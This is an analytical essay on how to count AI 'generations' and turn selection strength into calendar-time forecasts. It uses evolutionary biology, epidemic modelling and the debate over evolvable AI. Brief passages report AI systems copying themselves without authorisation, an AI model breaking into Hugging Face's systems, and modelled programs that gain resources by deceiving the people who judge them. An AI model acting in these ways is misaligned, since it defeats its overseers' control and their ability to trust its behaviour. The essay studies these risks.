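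Mutations build up more slowly when every copy is made from the same original than when copies are themselves copied. *Mechanisms of viral mutation* explains that the first method, called a stamping machine, leaves the frequency of mutants after one infection equal to the mutation rate, while the second raises it with every round. If 1 per cent of copies pick up an error, 1 per cent of a stamping machine's output has one, compared with 4.9 per cent after five rounds of copying copies. Model instances are all made from the stored file, so the millionth is as close to it as the first, and digital copying is normally exact.

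Instance turnover measures workload. Suppose a company runs 200 instances of its assistant at six in the morning and 1,000 at noon. The growth rate, r, is then ln 5 / 6, or 0.27 per hour. This growth comes from customer demand, and the number of instances will fall when the customers go to bed, so it isn't evidence that the assistant is well adapted. If the company runs two versions and moves its traffic to the better one, selection acts on the versions, and T is the time between one version and the next.

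### Cells, trunks and dandelions

Running instances of a model can be compared to the cells of a body, which divide constantly without producing a new animal. Olson (2021) points out that an organism spreads its genes, in the evolutionary sense, by producing more organisms, not by adding cells that carry them. In this comparison, the trained weights correspond to the organism, and starting another instance is like growing another cell.

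Unlike cells in a body, though, instances are physically separate. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, discusses plants that are hard to classify as one individual or many. A grove of quaking aspen can have thousands of trunks growing from one root system, and some biologists count the whole grove as a single evolutionary individual and each new trunk as growth. The ecologist Daniel Janzen extended the argument to dandelions that make seeds without sex. He regarded all the plants of one clone as a single very large tree without a trunk. A model with thousands of instances in several data centres is much like Janzen's dandelion.

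Counting an instance's lifetime incorrectly spoils any estimate of inheritance. Gorelick (2012) notes that measuring heritability requires knowing whether two individuals are siblings or parent and offspring. Someone who treated two successive instances as parent and offspring would find a close resemblance and might report high heritability when there was no inherited variation.

The comparison with cells fails in two ways. First, cells come from other cells, so copying errors accumulate. Godfrey-Smith describes an old oak whose branches diverged hundreds of years ago and are now separate lineages, each making its own pollen and ovules. Instances don't divide, and nothing that happens to one alters the stored weights, so their turnover is even less like evolution than that of cells. Second, an instance can write notes that later instances read, or text that the developer uses to train a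 successor, while a muscle cell ordinarily has no route into the next generation.

### The Navier–Stokes run

In September 2026, a group of roughly 10,000 AI instances running at once solved one of the best-known problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The proof came about 88 hours after the first agents started.

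If 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they accumulated 880,000 hours of running time, or about a century. OpenAI doesn't say how long one instance lasted. If each lasted an hour, there would have been 880,000 instance lives and 88 "generations", but if each ran for the full 88 hours, only 10,000 lives and one generation. The mathematics would be the same in both cases, so the count would mostly reflect how often the software restarted an agent.

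The weights did change during the run, because OpenAI was still training the model and moved its agents to a further-trained version when one became available. But the two versions were stages of one training run, which on Hugging Face would be a "snake" and count as one individual growing. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agents' work on fluids produced the new weights. Counting the switch as a birth would still give only one new generation of weights, compared with up to hundreds of thousands of instance lives.

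The findings that agents shared are harder to interpret. Lo and Zhao open their paper on adaptation with this run and say it resembles evolution, because the system generated variants, kept the promising ones and passed useful information to later attempts. The resemblance is real, but information moved in more than one way.

Agents within a group sent each other 2.7 million messages while solving the problem. A finding that spreads this way passes between running agents without creating new ones, as the cheating habit did in Vaid's networks. Bacteria similarly pick up resistance genes from unrelated neighbours, and Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to AI systems finding and incorporating existing code.

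OpenAI also moved findings between groups. Nearly 100 agents had spent about 50 hours on a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. When they solved it, OpenAI put their result into the prompts of agents it moved to Navier–Stokes. Later it used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group, and wrote follow-up prompts from them. A new agent that starts from such a prompt inherits ideas from many parents, while an agent that is already running only learns from it.

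Even on the generous reading, generations are measured by rounds of pooling. Two or three rounds in 88 hours would put generations between one and two days apart, however many instances started and stopped in that time. OpenAI also decided which problem deserved more agents and set up the pooling, so the ideas did not multiply on their own.

### What would make instances a population

Instance lifetimes would matter if running copies differed from one another, passed those differences to copies of their own, and multiplied at rates that depended on the differences, without a developer choosing among them. A program called Tierra met all these conditions decades ago. Its organisms were small programs that copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017) quotes Tierra's designer, Thomas Ray, who thought self-reproduction was essential because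 without it the simulator has to fix the rules of selection in advance.

Even then, T measures how long an agent runs before it copies itself, not its whole lifetime. An agent that runs for 30 days and makes its only copy on day 2 has a generation time of two days. The lifetime matters only because it limits how many copies the agent can make.

Recent experiments with language models meet some of the conditions. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. Software woke each agent on a schedule and rebuilt it from files it had written about itself, and an agent that used up its monthly budget counted as dead. The first agent initially woke every five minutes and spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. At that rate, an agent would go through about 24,000 sessions in twelve weeks but would still be one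 agent with no offspring. The six agents developed lasting differences in character, but the researchers had deployed each of them, so none was the offspring of another.

*A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) describes Spore.fun as a platform where AI agents issue crypto tokens. An agent may have two offspring once its tokens reach a set total value, and dies if the value falls too low. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) stresses that selection there comes from markets and online attention, with no predefined benchmark. But people still buy the tokens, and token holders vote on the offspring's traits.

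| System | Do differences pass to offspring? | What decides which copies multiply? | Event to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instances | No | Demand from users | None |
| Navier–Stokes agents | Perhaps, through pooled prompts | OpenAI | A round of pooling |
| OpenLife | No offspring | Nothing yet | None |
| Spore.fun | Yes | Token buyers | Reaching the set value |
| Tierra | Yes | Competition for memory and processing time | A program copying itself |

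In none of the four systems built on language models is the end of an instance the event to count.

### The dispute over evolvable AI

A 2026 exchange in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) concerned how close AI is to the bottom row. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry began it in April with a paper on "evolvable AI". Its abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. In digital ecosystems such as Tierra, selection has repeatedly produced parasites and cheats, even among very simple programs.

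The paper warns that breeding may not stay safe. Farmers bred animals for traits such as milk yield, which didn't make them harder to control, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that AI could evolve faster than organisms because it can inherit acquired traits and improve by design.

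The philosopher Maarten Boudry, who had argued alongside Simon Friederich in 2025 that developers domesticate AI, answered in a letter to PNAS and in a longer essay. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry accepts that AI reproducing in the wild would be dangerous but denies that current methods are leading there. He notes that even in the Darwin Gödel Machine, humans chose the coding tests that decide which agents reproduce. Müller and colleagues had objected that thousands of people now copy and modify open models, which they said looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry replies that dogs and medieval crops also had thousands of breeders with different preferences.

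He also points to chess programs, which became far stronger than any human without becoming harder to control. This example is weaker than it looks, because a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent with tools can act on other people's computers.

In their July reply, Müller and colleagues argue that breeders can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, and so may miss rare, catastrophic failures. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, in some cases without authorisation. They concede that this ability did not evolve, but say it makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible.

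Self-copying is good evidence that births can happen without a developer, but not that the other conditions hold, since exact copies, like the weight files in Hintze's comparison, can multiply into a serious problem without adapting. The failures that breeders might miss can also occur without an ecosystem. For example, the OpenAI research model that broke into Hugging Face's systems came from an ordinary developer's training process.

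After the reply, Boudry argued in *What Does AI Want?* that a deployed model has nothing at stake when it deceives someone, because its future spread does not depend on whether it succeeds. This is right for a single conversation, and it is a good reason to set selection per instance at zero. Over a longer period the claim is too strong. A model that wins users over can help to fund its successors, as in Lo and Zhao's model of coexistence, and this selection acts from one release to the next.

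If Boudry is right about the present, generations last as long as human breeders take to choose, from about a day for self-rewriting agents to months for releases. Müller and colleagues don't dispute this for systems that humans still breed. In their ecosystem scenario, T would shrink to the time an agent needs to make a working copy of itself, perhaps hours, and no one could lengthen it. Selection could shorten it further. In a population that doubles every day, r is 0.69 per day, so a variant that copies itself an hour sooner gains about 3 per cent per generation without producing more offspring.

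The generation time also affects how reassuring Boudry's argument is. In the first essay he says that a drive for self-preservation would take thousands of generations of blind selection to evolve unless somebody programmed it in, and in the second he says millions. With yearly generations, that means thousands or millions of years, longer than anyone plans for. With hourly generations, two million would take 228 years, but two thousand would take 83 days.

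Neither number comes from measurements of AI. Müller and colleagues have some reason to expect fewer generations than biological evolution took, since rewriting one prompt can completely change an agent's behaviour, as it did in Pilgrim and colleagues' market. But those agents evolved to write shorter or more careful sums, which is weak evidence of how quickly a lasting drive to survive would appear.

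Rana and Singh call for a regulatory check on five properties of a system: it can create instances by itself; its prompts, memories or code persist and are passed on; something varies them; something selects among them; and it has access to outside resources such as cloud computers. They would also require developers of powerful agents to keep lineage records of prompts, memory, adapters and merges. If those records included dates, a modeller could calculate T directly from them and see whether it was getting shorter.

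## Converting generations into calendar time

Dated lineage records would give a modeller the generation time, T. To forecast when a trait will become common, the modeller also needs the number of generations the change takes, which depends on the selection coefficient, s.

### The number of generations a favoured type needs

Suppose a share x of a population belongs to a favoured type and the remaining 1 − x belongs to a rival. The odds of the favoured type are the ratio of the two, x/(1 − x). If the favoured type leaves 1 + s offspring for every one that the rival leaves, each generation multiplies the odds by 1 + s, and n generations multiply them by (1 + s)^n. Taking logarithms and solving for n gives

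n = change in ln(x/(1 − x)) ÷ ln(1 + s)

When a type spreads from 1 to 99 per cent, its odds go from 1/99 to 99, so the logarithm of the odds rises by 2 × ln 99, or 9.19. With s = 0.05, the logarithm rises by ln(1 + s), or 0.0488, each generation, so the spread takes about 188 generations.

The type's share changes slowly when the type is rare or almost universal, so the rise from 10 to 90 per cent takes only 90 of the 188 generations. Starting from 0.01 per cent instead of 1 per cent adds about 95 generations. A hundredfold error in the starting share can thus lengthen the forecast by about half, but an error in the assumed time per generation can change it much more.

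The formula assumes that s stays constant. Chevin explains that this is true if the types do not affect each other and crowding does not change the difference between them. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, s is not constant because selection weakens as a run goes on.

For the invented assistant, 188 generations could last for any of these periods:

| Event counted as a generation | Generations per year | Time from 1 to 99 per cent at s = 0.05 |
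|---|---|---|
| Yearly release | 1 | 188 years |
| Weekly fine-tuning run | 52 | 3.6 years |
| Daily memory change | 365 | 6 months |
| Hourly session | 8,760 | 8 days |

The forecasts disagree because every row uses s = 0.05, whatever the length of a generation. This is the same mistake as using an s measured per week while counting generations in releases. With one release a year, an advantage of 5 per cent per release multiplies the odds by 1.05 in a year. The same advantage per weekly run multiplies them by 12.6, and per day by about 54 million.

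### The same rise on two clocks

A modeller can avoid this mistake by starting from an observed change. Suppose a type rises from 10 to 50 per cent of a developer's running copies in one year. Its odds go from 1/9 to 1, a ninefold increase. If a generation lasts a year, 1 + s is 9, so s is 8. If a generation lasts a week, 1 + s is the 52nd root of 9, so s is about 0.043.

The two coefficients give the same forecast. The type reaches 90 per cent one year after it passed 50 per cent, and 99 per cent after about 2.1 years.

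The growth advantage can be calculated from the records without defining a generation. It is the change in the logarithm of the odds per unit of time, which here is ln 9, or about 2.2, per year. *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy* shows that when two cell lines grow exponentially without interacting, this advantage equals the difference between their growth rates, r.

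Multiplying the growth advantage by the generation time T converts it to a value per generation. *Distribution of fitness effects of cross-species transformation* does this for competing strains of bacteria. *Analyzing and Modeling the Spread of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron Lineages BA.1 and BA.2* does it for coronavirus variants in France. It first measures their growth advantage over 21-day windows, each longer than four generations of infection.

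The product is ln(1 + s), although many biologists call it s. The difference hardly matters for short generations. In the weekly example, ln(1 + s) is 0.042 and s is 0.043, but in the yearly example, ln(1 + s) is 2.2 and s is 8. A modeller who used 2.2 as s in the spread formula would forecast that the spread would take almost twice as long as it really does.

An error in T also distorts the strength of selection a modeller infers from a known rise. In *The importance of the generation interval in investigating dynamics and control*, Park, Bolker and colleagues (2022) considered a variant whose growth rate exceeded an older strain's by 0.1 per day, about what British data showed for the Alpha variant. If both strains had a mean generation interval of five days and the older strain was holding steady, each Alpha infection caused 1.61 times as many new infections as an infection with the older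 strain. This ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.3 when they varied Alpha's interval from two thirds to one and a half times the older strain's and considered both growing and shrinking epidemics.

Most other parameters in an evolutionary model need converting too. The table shows how to replace one long generation with n short ones.

| Parameter | Value per short generation | Example, yearly to weekly |
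|---|---|---|
| Selection coefficient, s | (1 + s)^(1/n) − 1 | 8 becomes 0.043 |
| Chance of an event, such as retirement | 1 − (1 − chance)^(1/n) | 65% becomes 2% |
| Share of a gap that learning closes | 1 − (1 − share)^(1/n) | 10% becomes 0.2% |
| Growth factor of the population | factor^(1/n) | 4 becomes 1.027 |
| Steady shift in a trait | shift ÷ n | 3.65 units becomes 0.07 |

Heritability has no such formula, because it depends on what a particular copying event passes on.

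These conversions apply when only the description changes. If the developer starts releasing models more often, the effect depends on why the type is gaining. Suppose customers compare versions only when a new one comes out, and each comparison multiplies the type's odds by nine. Moving from yearly to quarterly releases would then let the type rise from 10 to 50 per cent in three months instead of a year. If customers instead switch a few at a time throughout the year, the new schedule does not affect how fast the type rises.

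Park and colleagues face a similar choice when they predict how a variant will spread after people reduce their contacts. They prefer to hold the variant's advantage per infection constant and let its advantage per day change, because fewer contacts reduce infections from both strains by the same proportion. A modeller of AI needs a comparable reason for holding either the advantage per generation or the advantage per unit of time constant.

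### Lo and Zhao's results in years

In their paper on coexistence, Lo and Zhao simulate what happens after humans stop controlling which AI systems multiply. Nearly all the systems are helpful at the start because of penalties and rewards. When the penalties and rewards end, selection moves the population towards the share of helpful behaviour that lets AI lineages grow fastest. In three example cases, the population took a median of between 600 and 2,200 AI generations to come within 0.05 of that share.

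| Length of one training-deployment cycle | Time for 600 to 2,200 generations |
|---|---|
| One year | 600 to 2,200 years |
| Six months | 300 to 1,100 years |
| Three months | 150 to 550 years |
| One week | 12 to 42 years |

Lo and Zhao assume 50 AI generations per human generation, so each AI generation lasts roughly six months, and they estimate that the change takes 12 to 45 human generations. People could easily miss a change this slow. The average share of helpful behaviour over the first human generation is at least 0.87 in all three cases, even though it eventually falls to 0.20 in one of them.

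Selection is slow here because the competing lineages grow at nearly the same rate. Lo and Zhao prove a lower limit on the average time the best lineage needs to overtake another. The limit is the logarithm of the best lineage's initial size disadvantage, divided by its growth advantage, so it closely resembles the spread formula.

In one of their examples, the best lineage helps humans half the time. It gains 0.017 per cycle on a lineage that always helps, but only 0.005 on one that helps three quarters of the time. If the best lineage starts at a hundredth of its rival's size, it needs at least 276 cycles on average to overtake the first and 910 to overtake the second. If each cycle lasts six months, those minimums are 138 and 455 years.

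The weekly row in the table above is the least reliable because it uses the same chance of a shared failure per cycle even though the cycles are much shorter. A 5 per cent chance per cycle means a failure about every ten years with six-month cycles, but every 20 weeks with weekly ones. If the modeller instead spreads the failures and the cost of helping over the weeks, each weekly cycle brings about a 26th of the selection in a six-month cycle, and the forecast returns to roughly 300 to 1,100 years.

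The paper also gives an example of erosion, in which humans support helpful and unhelpful systems equally. Helping reduces an instance's offspring by 5 per cent per cycle, and shared failures are rare. Over one human generation, or 50 cycles, the size of a lineage that always helps relative to one that never helps falls to 0.95^50, or about 0.077, of its initial value.

With 25 cycles per human generation, it would keep 0.28 of its relative size, and with 120 cycles only 0.002. These figures assume that helping reduces relative size by 5 per cent per cycle, however long a cycle lasts. It would keep 0.077 in both cases if the reduction were about 9.8 per cent per cycle with 25 cycles and 2.1 per cent with 120.

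The right assumption depends on how instances fund their successors. If the developer rents its computers, it uses each cycle's income to pay for the next cycle's computing. Giving up 5 per cent of income then means 5 per cent fewer instances in the next cycle, whether a cycle lasts a week or a year, so shorter cycles speed up the erosion.

If the developer owns its computers, income only adds to the stock. Suppose a year's income buys one new computer for each one already in use. Giving up a tenth of that income reduces the offspring per instance from 2 to 1.9, or by 5 per cent. A week's income buys only about 0.02 of a computer for each one in use, so giving up a tenth of it reduces offspring by about 0.2 per cent. Because the reduction per cycle is smaller when cycles are shorter, shortening them makes much less difference to the erosion over a human generation.

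### The p/c limit and its time unit

Lo and Zhao's limit on helpful behaviour, p/c, has the same problem, because the chance of a shared failure, p, and the cost of helping, c, are both defined per cycle. Suppose the earlier values of 0.02 and 0.10 apply to a six-month cycle, and the modeller switches to weekly cycles, 26 to each original cycle.

| Clock | p | c | Limit on helpful behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
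| Six months | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| One week, converting only p | 0.00078 | 0.10 | 0.008 |
| One week, converting both | 0.00078 | 0.0040 | 0.19 |

Both p and c need converting. It is easy to miss c because it looks like a plain fraction with no unit of time, while p covers power cuts and hardware faults, which obviously depend on calendar time. But if c stays at 10 per cent per week, helping reduces an instance's potential offspring by about 94 per cent over six months, instead of 10 per cent. The limit of 0.008, which leaves c unconverted, is right only if helping really causes a 10 per cent loss in each weekly cycle, as it might with rented computers.

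Converting both the chances and the costs leaves a small difference, 0.19 instead of 0.20, because they compound rather than add. As cycles get shorter still, the value approaches 0.192.

Nearly the same ratio determines how self-sufficient AI systems can become before selection stops favouring any help. With the six-month values, this happens once a lineage can restore itself after a failure about a fifth as well as humans can restore it. Mistakenly converting the units of p alone would lower that threshold to less than 1 per cent and make helpful behaviour look far more fragile.

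### Selection on generation time

If two types have the same R0, the one that reproduces sooner increases its share of a growing population. A type with a shorter T can even outgrow one with a higher R0. Suppose a fast lineage leaves two offspring per individual every three months, while a slow lineage leaves four every year. The fast lineage has the lower R0, but it doubles four times a year and so grows by a factor of 16, while the slow one grows by a factor of 4. If the fast lineage starts at 1 per cent of the population, it reaches half in 3.3 years. The slow lineage would need an R0 of 16 to grow as fast.

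This result depends on what limits the population. If the operator shuts down the same proportion of each lineage every month, the fast lineage keeps its full advantage. If a shortage of computers halves the number of offspring at every birth, the fast lineage's growth is reduced four times a year and the slow one's only once. The fast lineage then stops growing, because each individual only replaces itself, while the slow one still doubles every year. Limiting new copies and shutting down existing ones could therefore favour opposite kinds of AI lineage, even if both rules kept the total population the same size.

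Blanquart, Hozé and colleagues (2022) found in *Selection for infectivity profiles in slow and fast epidemics* that when two virus variants cause the same number of infections per case, selection favours the one with the shorter generation while the epidemic grows and the one with the longer generation while it shrinks. In some of their simulations, a fast variant became more common, then less common as transmission declined. For AI, a period of rapid data centre construction could similarly favour lineages with short cycles, and a later shortage could favour slower ones.

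A lineage's share can rise because it leaves more offspring or because it leaves them sooner, and the rise alone does not show which. Blanquart and colleagues could separate the two only by comparing periods in which the epidemic grew at different speeds. They estimated that Alpha caused 54 per cent more infections per case than earlier strains, with a similar generation time. In tests on simulated data, their method nearly always estimated the advantage in offspring accurately, but it estimated the generation time well only when the samples and the changes in transmission were large.

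The two kinds of advantage also differ while a type is rare. Cui and Yuan (2018), in *Fixation probability of a beneficial mutation conferring decreased generation time*, compare mutants that have more offspring with mutants that have the usual number sooner. If ordinary individuals have two offspring, a generation 6.6 per cent shorter produces the same growth as 5 per cent more offspring. But a single mutant with more offspring has about a 10 per cent chance of escaping early extinction, while one with the shorter generation has about a 7 per cent chance. The spread formula leaves out this risk because it starts with an established type.

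Faster progress per generation does not always mean faster progress per year. In Lo and Zhao's paper on adaptation, a population with inherited learning needs 22 generations to recover from a change in its environment. Selection alone needs about 145 generations, and learning combined with a search among new variants needs 6.2.

This ranking assumes that a generation lasts equally long in all three cases. If a company moved traffic between versions every day but passed on what the versions had learned only at yearly releases, 145 generations of selection would take less than five months, while 22 generations of learning would take 22 years.

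Testing more variants can make each generation longer. With one new variant per generation, the population recovers in 6.2 generations, and with ten it recovers in 3.9. If the system tests all the variants at the same time, ten are clearly better. But suppose it tests them one after another, and each test takes a fifth as long as the learning in that generation. If the learning takes one unit of time, a generation lasts 1.2 units with one variant and 3 with ten. Recovery then takes 7.4 units with one variant and 11.7 with ten, so the larger search takes longer even though it needs fewer generations.

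### Thousands of years of evolution in one year

The spread formula can also test claims about how fast AI might evolve. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) writes that evolution takes thousands of years to change a species drastically, but that AI systems could go through the same process in a year. He argues that the number of generations matters, not the absolute time.

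He does not say how large a drastic change is, so a modest test is the spread of one trait from 1 to 99 per cent. At s = 0.05, this takes about 4,700 years in an animal with a 25-year generation. With the same s, AI systems would need a generation of just under two days to do it in one year. The self-rewriting agents in AIDE² and the Darwin Gödel Machine already have generations about that short.

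If generations are longer, each one must bring more change.

| Generation | Generations per year | s needed to go from 1 to 99 per cent in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly release | 1 | 9,800 |
| Release every 52 days | 7 | 2.7 |
| Weekly fine-tuning run | 52 | 0.19 |
| Daily rewrite that produces a new agent | 365 | 0.026 |

The advantage needed with weekly releases is well below Alpha's 0.54 per infection. With releases every 52 days it is high, but a developer could reach it by moving most of its computers to the favoured type at each release. With yearly releases, the favoured type would have to leave 9,801 copies for every one its rival leaves, which in practice means replacing the whole population in one step.

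Hendrycks's one-year claim is therefore plausible for a single trait that some AI systems already have, if generations last days or weeks or if each release brings a large change. It is harder to defend for a drastic change in many traits, because the calculation leaves out the time useful variants take to appear.

In his faster scenario, which he labels as hypothetical, several AI generations pass in a few minutes, and millions or billions pass in one human lifetime. If a lifetime is 80 years, a million generations would last 42 minutes each, and a billion would last 2.5 seconds each. At the AIDE² pace of about one generation per day, 80 years would contain about 29,000 generations.

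Part of the gap comes from what Hendrycks counts as a generation. He requires only that each version resemble the one before it, which he says does not require reproduction. By that definition, an AI that edited its own code a thousand times an hour could go through a thousand generations an hour. But if each edit overwrites the previous version, the edits are growth within a single AI rather than new generations.

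### Reporting an estimate

An estimate of evolutionary speed is easy to check if the modeller reports it in this order:

1. Name the event that counts as a generation, and give T with a range and the source of the dates.
2. Give the shares of each type at the start and end of a dated period, and calculate the growth advantage per year.
3. Convert that advantage into s for the chosen T, and state whether s is a proportion or a logarithm.
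4. Give a unit of time for every other parameter, and identify any that stay the same per cycle when the cycle gets shorter.
5. Make the forecast in calendar time, then repeat it with a different T after converting the parameters. Any difference beyond small rounding effects should come from the parameters identified in step 4.

When nobody has observed a rise, and s is only an assumption or comes from a different system, the second step is impossible and the forecast depends directly on T. The modeller should then report the result for every plausible generation time, even if the range covers several orders of magnitude.

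For the type that rose from 10 to 50 per cent, a report might give a growth advantage of 2.2 per year and forecast a share of 90 per cent after one more year. It might also define a generation as one weekly fine-tuning run, so that T is seven days and s, as a proportion, is 0.043. A reader who prefers to count yearly releases can change T to one year and s to 8, and should get the same date for reaching 90 per cent.

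## Allowing for the size and direction of each change

A modeller who chooses the right generation time and converts every parameter correctly can still misjudge how far AI will have changed by a given date, because that also depends on the size and direction of the change in each generation. Biologists usually model these changes as small and undirected, meaning that mutations arise whether or not they help. AI developers, however, can redesign a model between releases, and they do so to improve it.

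Suppose two teams each take an assistant through ten generations in a year. One team edits a line of the system prompt each time. The other makes the same edits but also replaces the underlying model once. T is 36.5 days for both, but the second assistant will probably have changed far more. Hendrycks leaves out this difference when he argues that the number of generations matters and absolute time does not.

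### Darwins and haldanes

Biologists have two standard units for the speed of evolution. The darwin measures proportional change per million years:

rate in darwins = ln(later average ÷ earlier average) ÷ time in millions of years

The haldane measures change in standard deviations per generation. The standard deviation describes how widely individuals vary around the average, so the haldane compares the size of a change with the variation available to selection.

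Suppose an assistant's average answer shrinks from 200 words to 180 in a year, and the standard deviation between versions is 40 words. The rate is about 105,000 darwins, however long a generation is. In haldanes, it is 0.5 if a generation lasts a year and about 0.01 if it lasts a week.

Measuring a change in haldanes can show when selection alone is unlikely to explain it. If a trait follows a bell curve and only the top 1 per cent of individuals reproduce, the average rises by about 2.7 standard deviations in one generation, even with perfect inheritance. A larger jump suggests that the designers went beyond the variation that already existed.

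The darwin works well for lengths and weights but badly for test scores. GPT-6 Astra's rise from 18.1 to 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench came 56 days after the release of GPT-5.6, a rate of 5.4 million darwins. If we count failures instead of successes, the same change is a fall from 81.9 to 58.6 per cent, or 2.2 million darwins.

### Pots, pipes and arrowheads

Archaeologists also have trouble defining a generation, because people can copy a pot at any time. In *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, Perreault (2012) compared 573 rates of change in objects such as pots, clay pipes and arrowheads with 503 rates of change in animals' bodies. He measured the rates in darwins, partly because the generation time of culture is unclear.

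| Interval measured | Typical animal rate | Typical technology rate | Technology ÷ animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 14,707 darwins | 21,989 darwins | 1.5 |
| 1,000 years | 61 darwins | 349 darwins | 5.7 |

In Perreault's data, technology changed faster than biological traits, but both rates were much lower over longer intervals. Measuring a technology over ten times as long cuts its apparent rate to about a quarter. This happens because short-term changes often reverse and many traits eventually stop changing, so net change grows more slowly than elapsed time. If AI behaves similarly, a rate measured between two releases isn't comparable with one measured over several years.

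Perreault then repeated the comparison per generation, leaving out fossils because their generation times are poorly known. He used a human generation of 20 years for technology, which still changed faster than animals did.

This result measures how much technology changes in one human generation, which is useful for asking whether culture helps a long-lived species adapt. It does not measure how much a design changes each time somebody copies it. If potters copied one another every two years, the average change per copy would be a tenth of the change per human generation.

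Inside Science reports that Perreault also criticized a similar comparison by Leroi and his team for ignoring generation time. The team used animals with generations of about a year, and Perreault thought they should have asked how fast moths and snails would evolve if they lived as long as humans.

### How often changes help

Few biological mutations are beneficial. In *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, Spiro (2026) estimated the share of changes to AI models that are beneficial, using 935 ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or alter part of a model and measure the effect. Of the 568 experiments that removed a whole component, 68 per cent made performance worse, 19 per cent hardly changed it and 13 per cent improved it. In the organisms Spiro used for comparison, between 1 and 6 per cent of mutations were beneficial.

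Spiro attributes the difference to directed search, since researchers test changes they think might help. But the figure depends heavily on how Spiro collected the data. None of the 140 experiments chosen by hand were improvements, while 15.3 per cent of the 795 that a language model extracted from papers were. Removing part of a finished model is also a poor substitute for designing its successor. In the main run of AIDE², where an agent was trying to improve another agent's code, the system accepted only 7 of 99 proposals.

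The sizes of the effects matter more for a generation count. Most were small and a few were very large, so the average depends heavily on those few. New designs also came in bursts. Spiro counted 125 named architectures from 2012 to 2024, with peaks of 16 in 2017 and 19 in 2021.

### Programs that design their successors

Harris replaces random mutation with design. In his model, each program designs successors, and the possible designs form a branching tree, so a lineage never returns to an earlier design. Humans control only each program's fitness, which is how much computing power its descendants receive. A fitness of 2 means the descendants get twice as much as the program had.

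Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model. If every program can design only one successor, and that successor is always worse, average fitness falls in every generation. Humans can refuse to fund the successor, but they can't make the program design a better one.

Even when there are several branches, the fittest program now may not have the most successful descendants. In this small tree, the numbers are fitnesses:

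```
Root ─┬─ A: 3 ── 1 ── 1 ── 1 ...
      └─ B: 1 ── 2 ── 2 ── 2 ...
```

If A and B start with one unit of computing power each, their lines grow as follows.

| Generations later | A's line | B's line | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 40% |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 57% |
| 10 | 3 | 512 | 99% |

Harris calls the long-run growth factor per generation the lineage exponent. It is 1 for A and 2 for B, so B's line takes over even though A was three times as fit at the start. Someone relying on a selection coefficient measured in the first generation would have predicted that A's line would win.

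Another of Harris's examples shows how much the size of a change can matter. The first program has a fitness of 1, and its successors are 0.5 better or worse, with equal probability. The next change is 0.25 in either direction, then 0.125, and so on. The first change is as large as all the later ones combined, so a lineage that starts by getting worse can never quite get back to 1, and one that starts by getting better can never fall as far as 1.

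Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value if two further conditions hold. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only makes copies of itself.

For example, suppose a program has a fitness of 2 and each redesign halves that fitness. The table compares the results with no locked copies and with a tenth of every program's offspring locked.

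| Generation | Average fitness, no locking | Average fitness, one tenth locked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 1.71 |

The locked copies of the first program double in every generation while the redesigned programs dwindle, so the average recovers towards 2. AIDE² has a similar safeguard because it starts every proposal from the best agent so far. Storing old weights is not enough to give a company this safeguard, because the locked copies have to keep running and multiplying for it to work.

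High fitness is useful only if humans reward the right things. Harris considers programs that gain computing power both by being capable and by deceiving the people who judge them. If the contributions of capability and deception add up and evolve independently, the same conditions drive both to their maximum.

All the programs in this model move to the next generation together, after a fixed time for designing successors. If that time is a week, a program that finishes in an hour has no advantage over one that takes the whole week, but a program that misses the deadline loses fitness. If lineages could keep their own timetables, the lineage exponent could predict the wrong winner, because it doesn't account for how long each generation lasts. The model suits an experiment with one timetable better than a market where developers release AI models whenever they are ready.

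### Selection, learning and search

In their paper on adaptation, Lo and Zhao also measure speed in generations, but they specify how far each generation can move. Individuals in their model choose between two actions, only one of which succeeds in each generation. Those who choose the other leave no offspring. A lineage whose members all choose the same action will eventually die out, so in the fastest-growing lineage, the share of members choosing each action matches its chance of success. If the first action succeeds 60 per cent of the time, 60 per cent of the lineage should choose it.

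In the main example, the odds for the first action change from 40 to 60 per cent. One individual in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already chooses it 60 per cent of the time, and the rest belong to a lineage that still chooses it 40 per cent of the time. The population can adapt in three ways:

- **Darwinian:** behaviour never changes within a lineage, so the better lineage has to replace the other.
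- **Lamarckian:** the worse lineage also learns, closing a tenth of the gap in each generation, and its offspring inherit the improvement.
- **Agent-directed:** before learning, the worse lineage also generates n variants of itself, each of which closes a random share of the gap, up to half. An evaluator keeps the best one.

The next table gives the average number of generations the population needs to reduce its growth shortfall to a given share of the original.

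| Shortfall left | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
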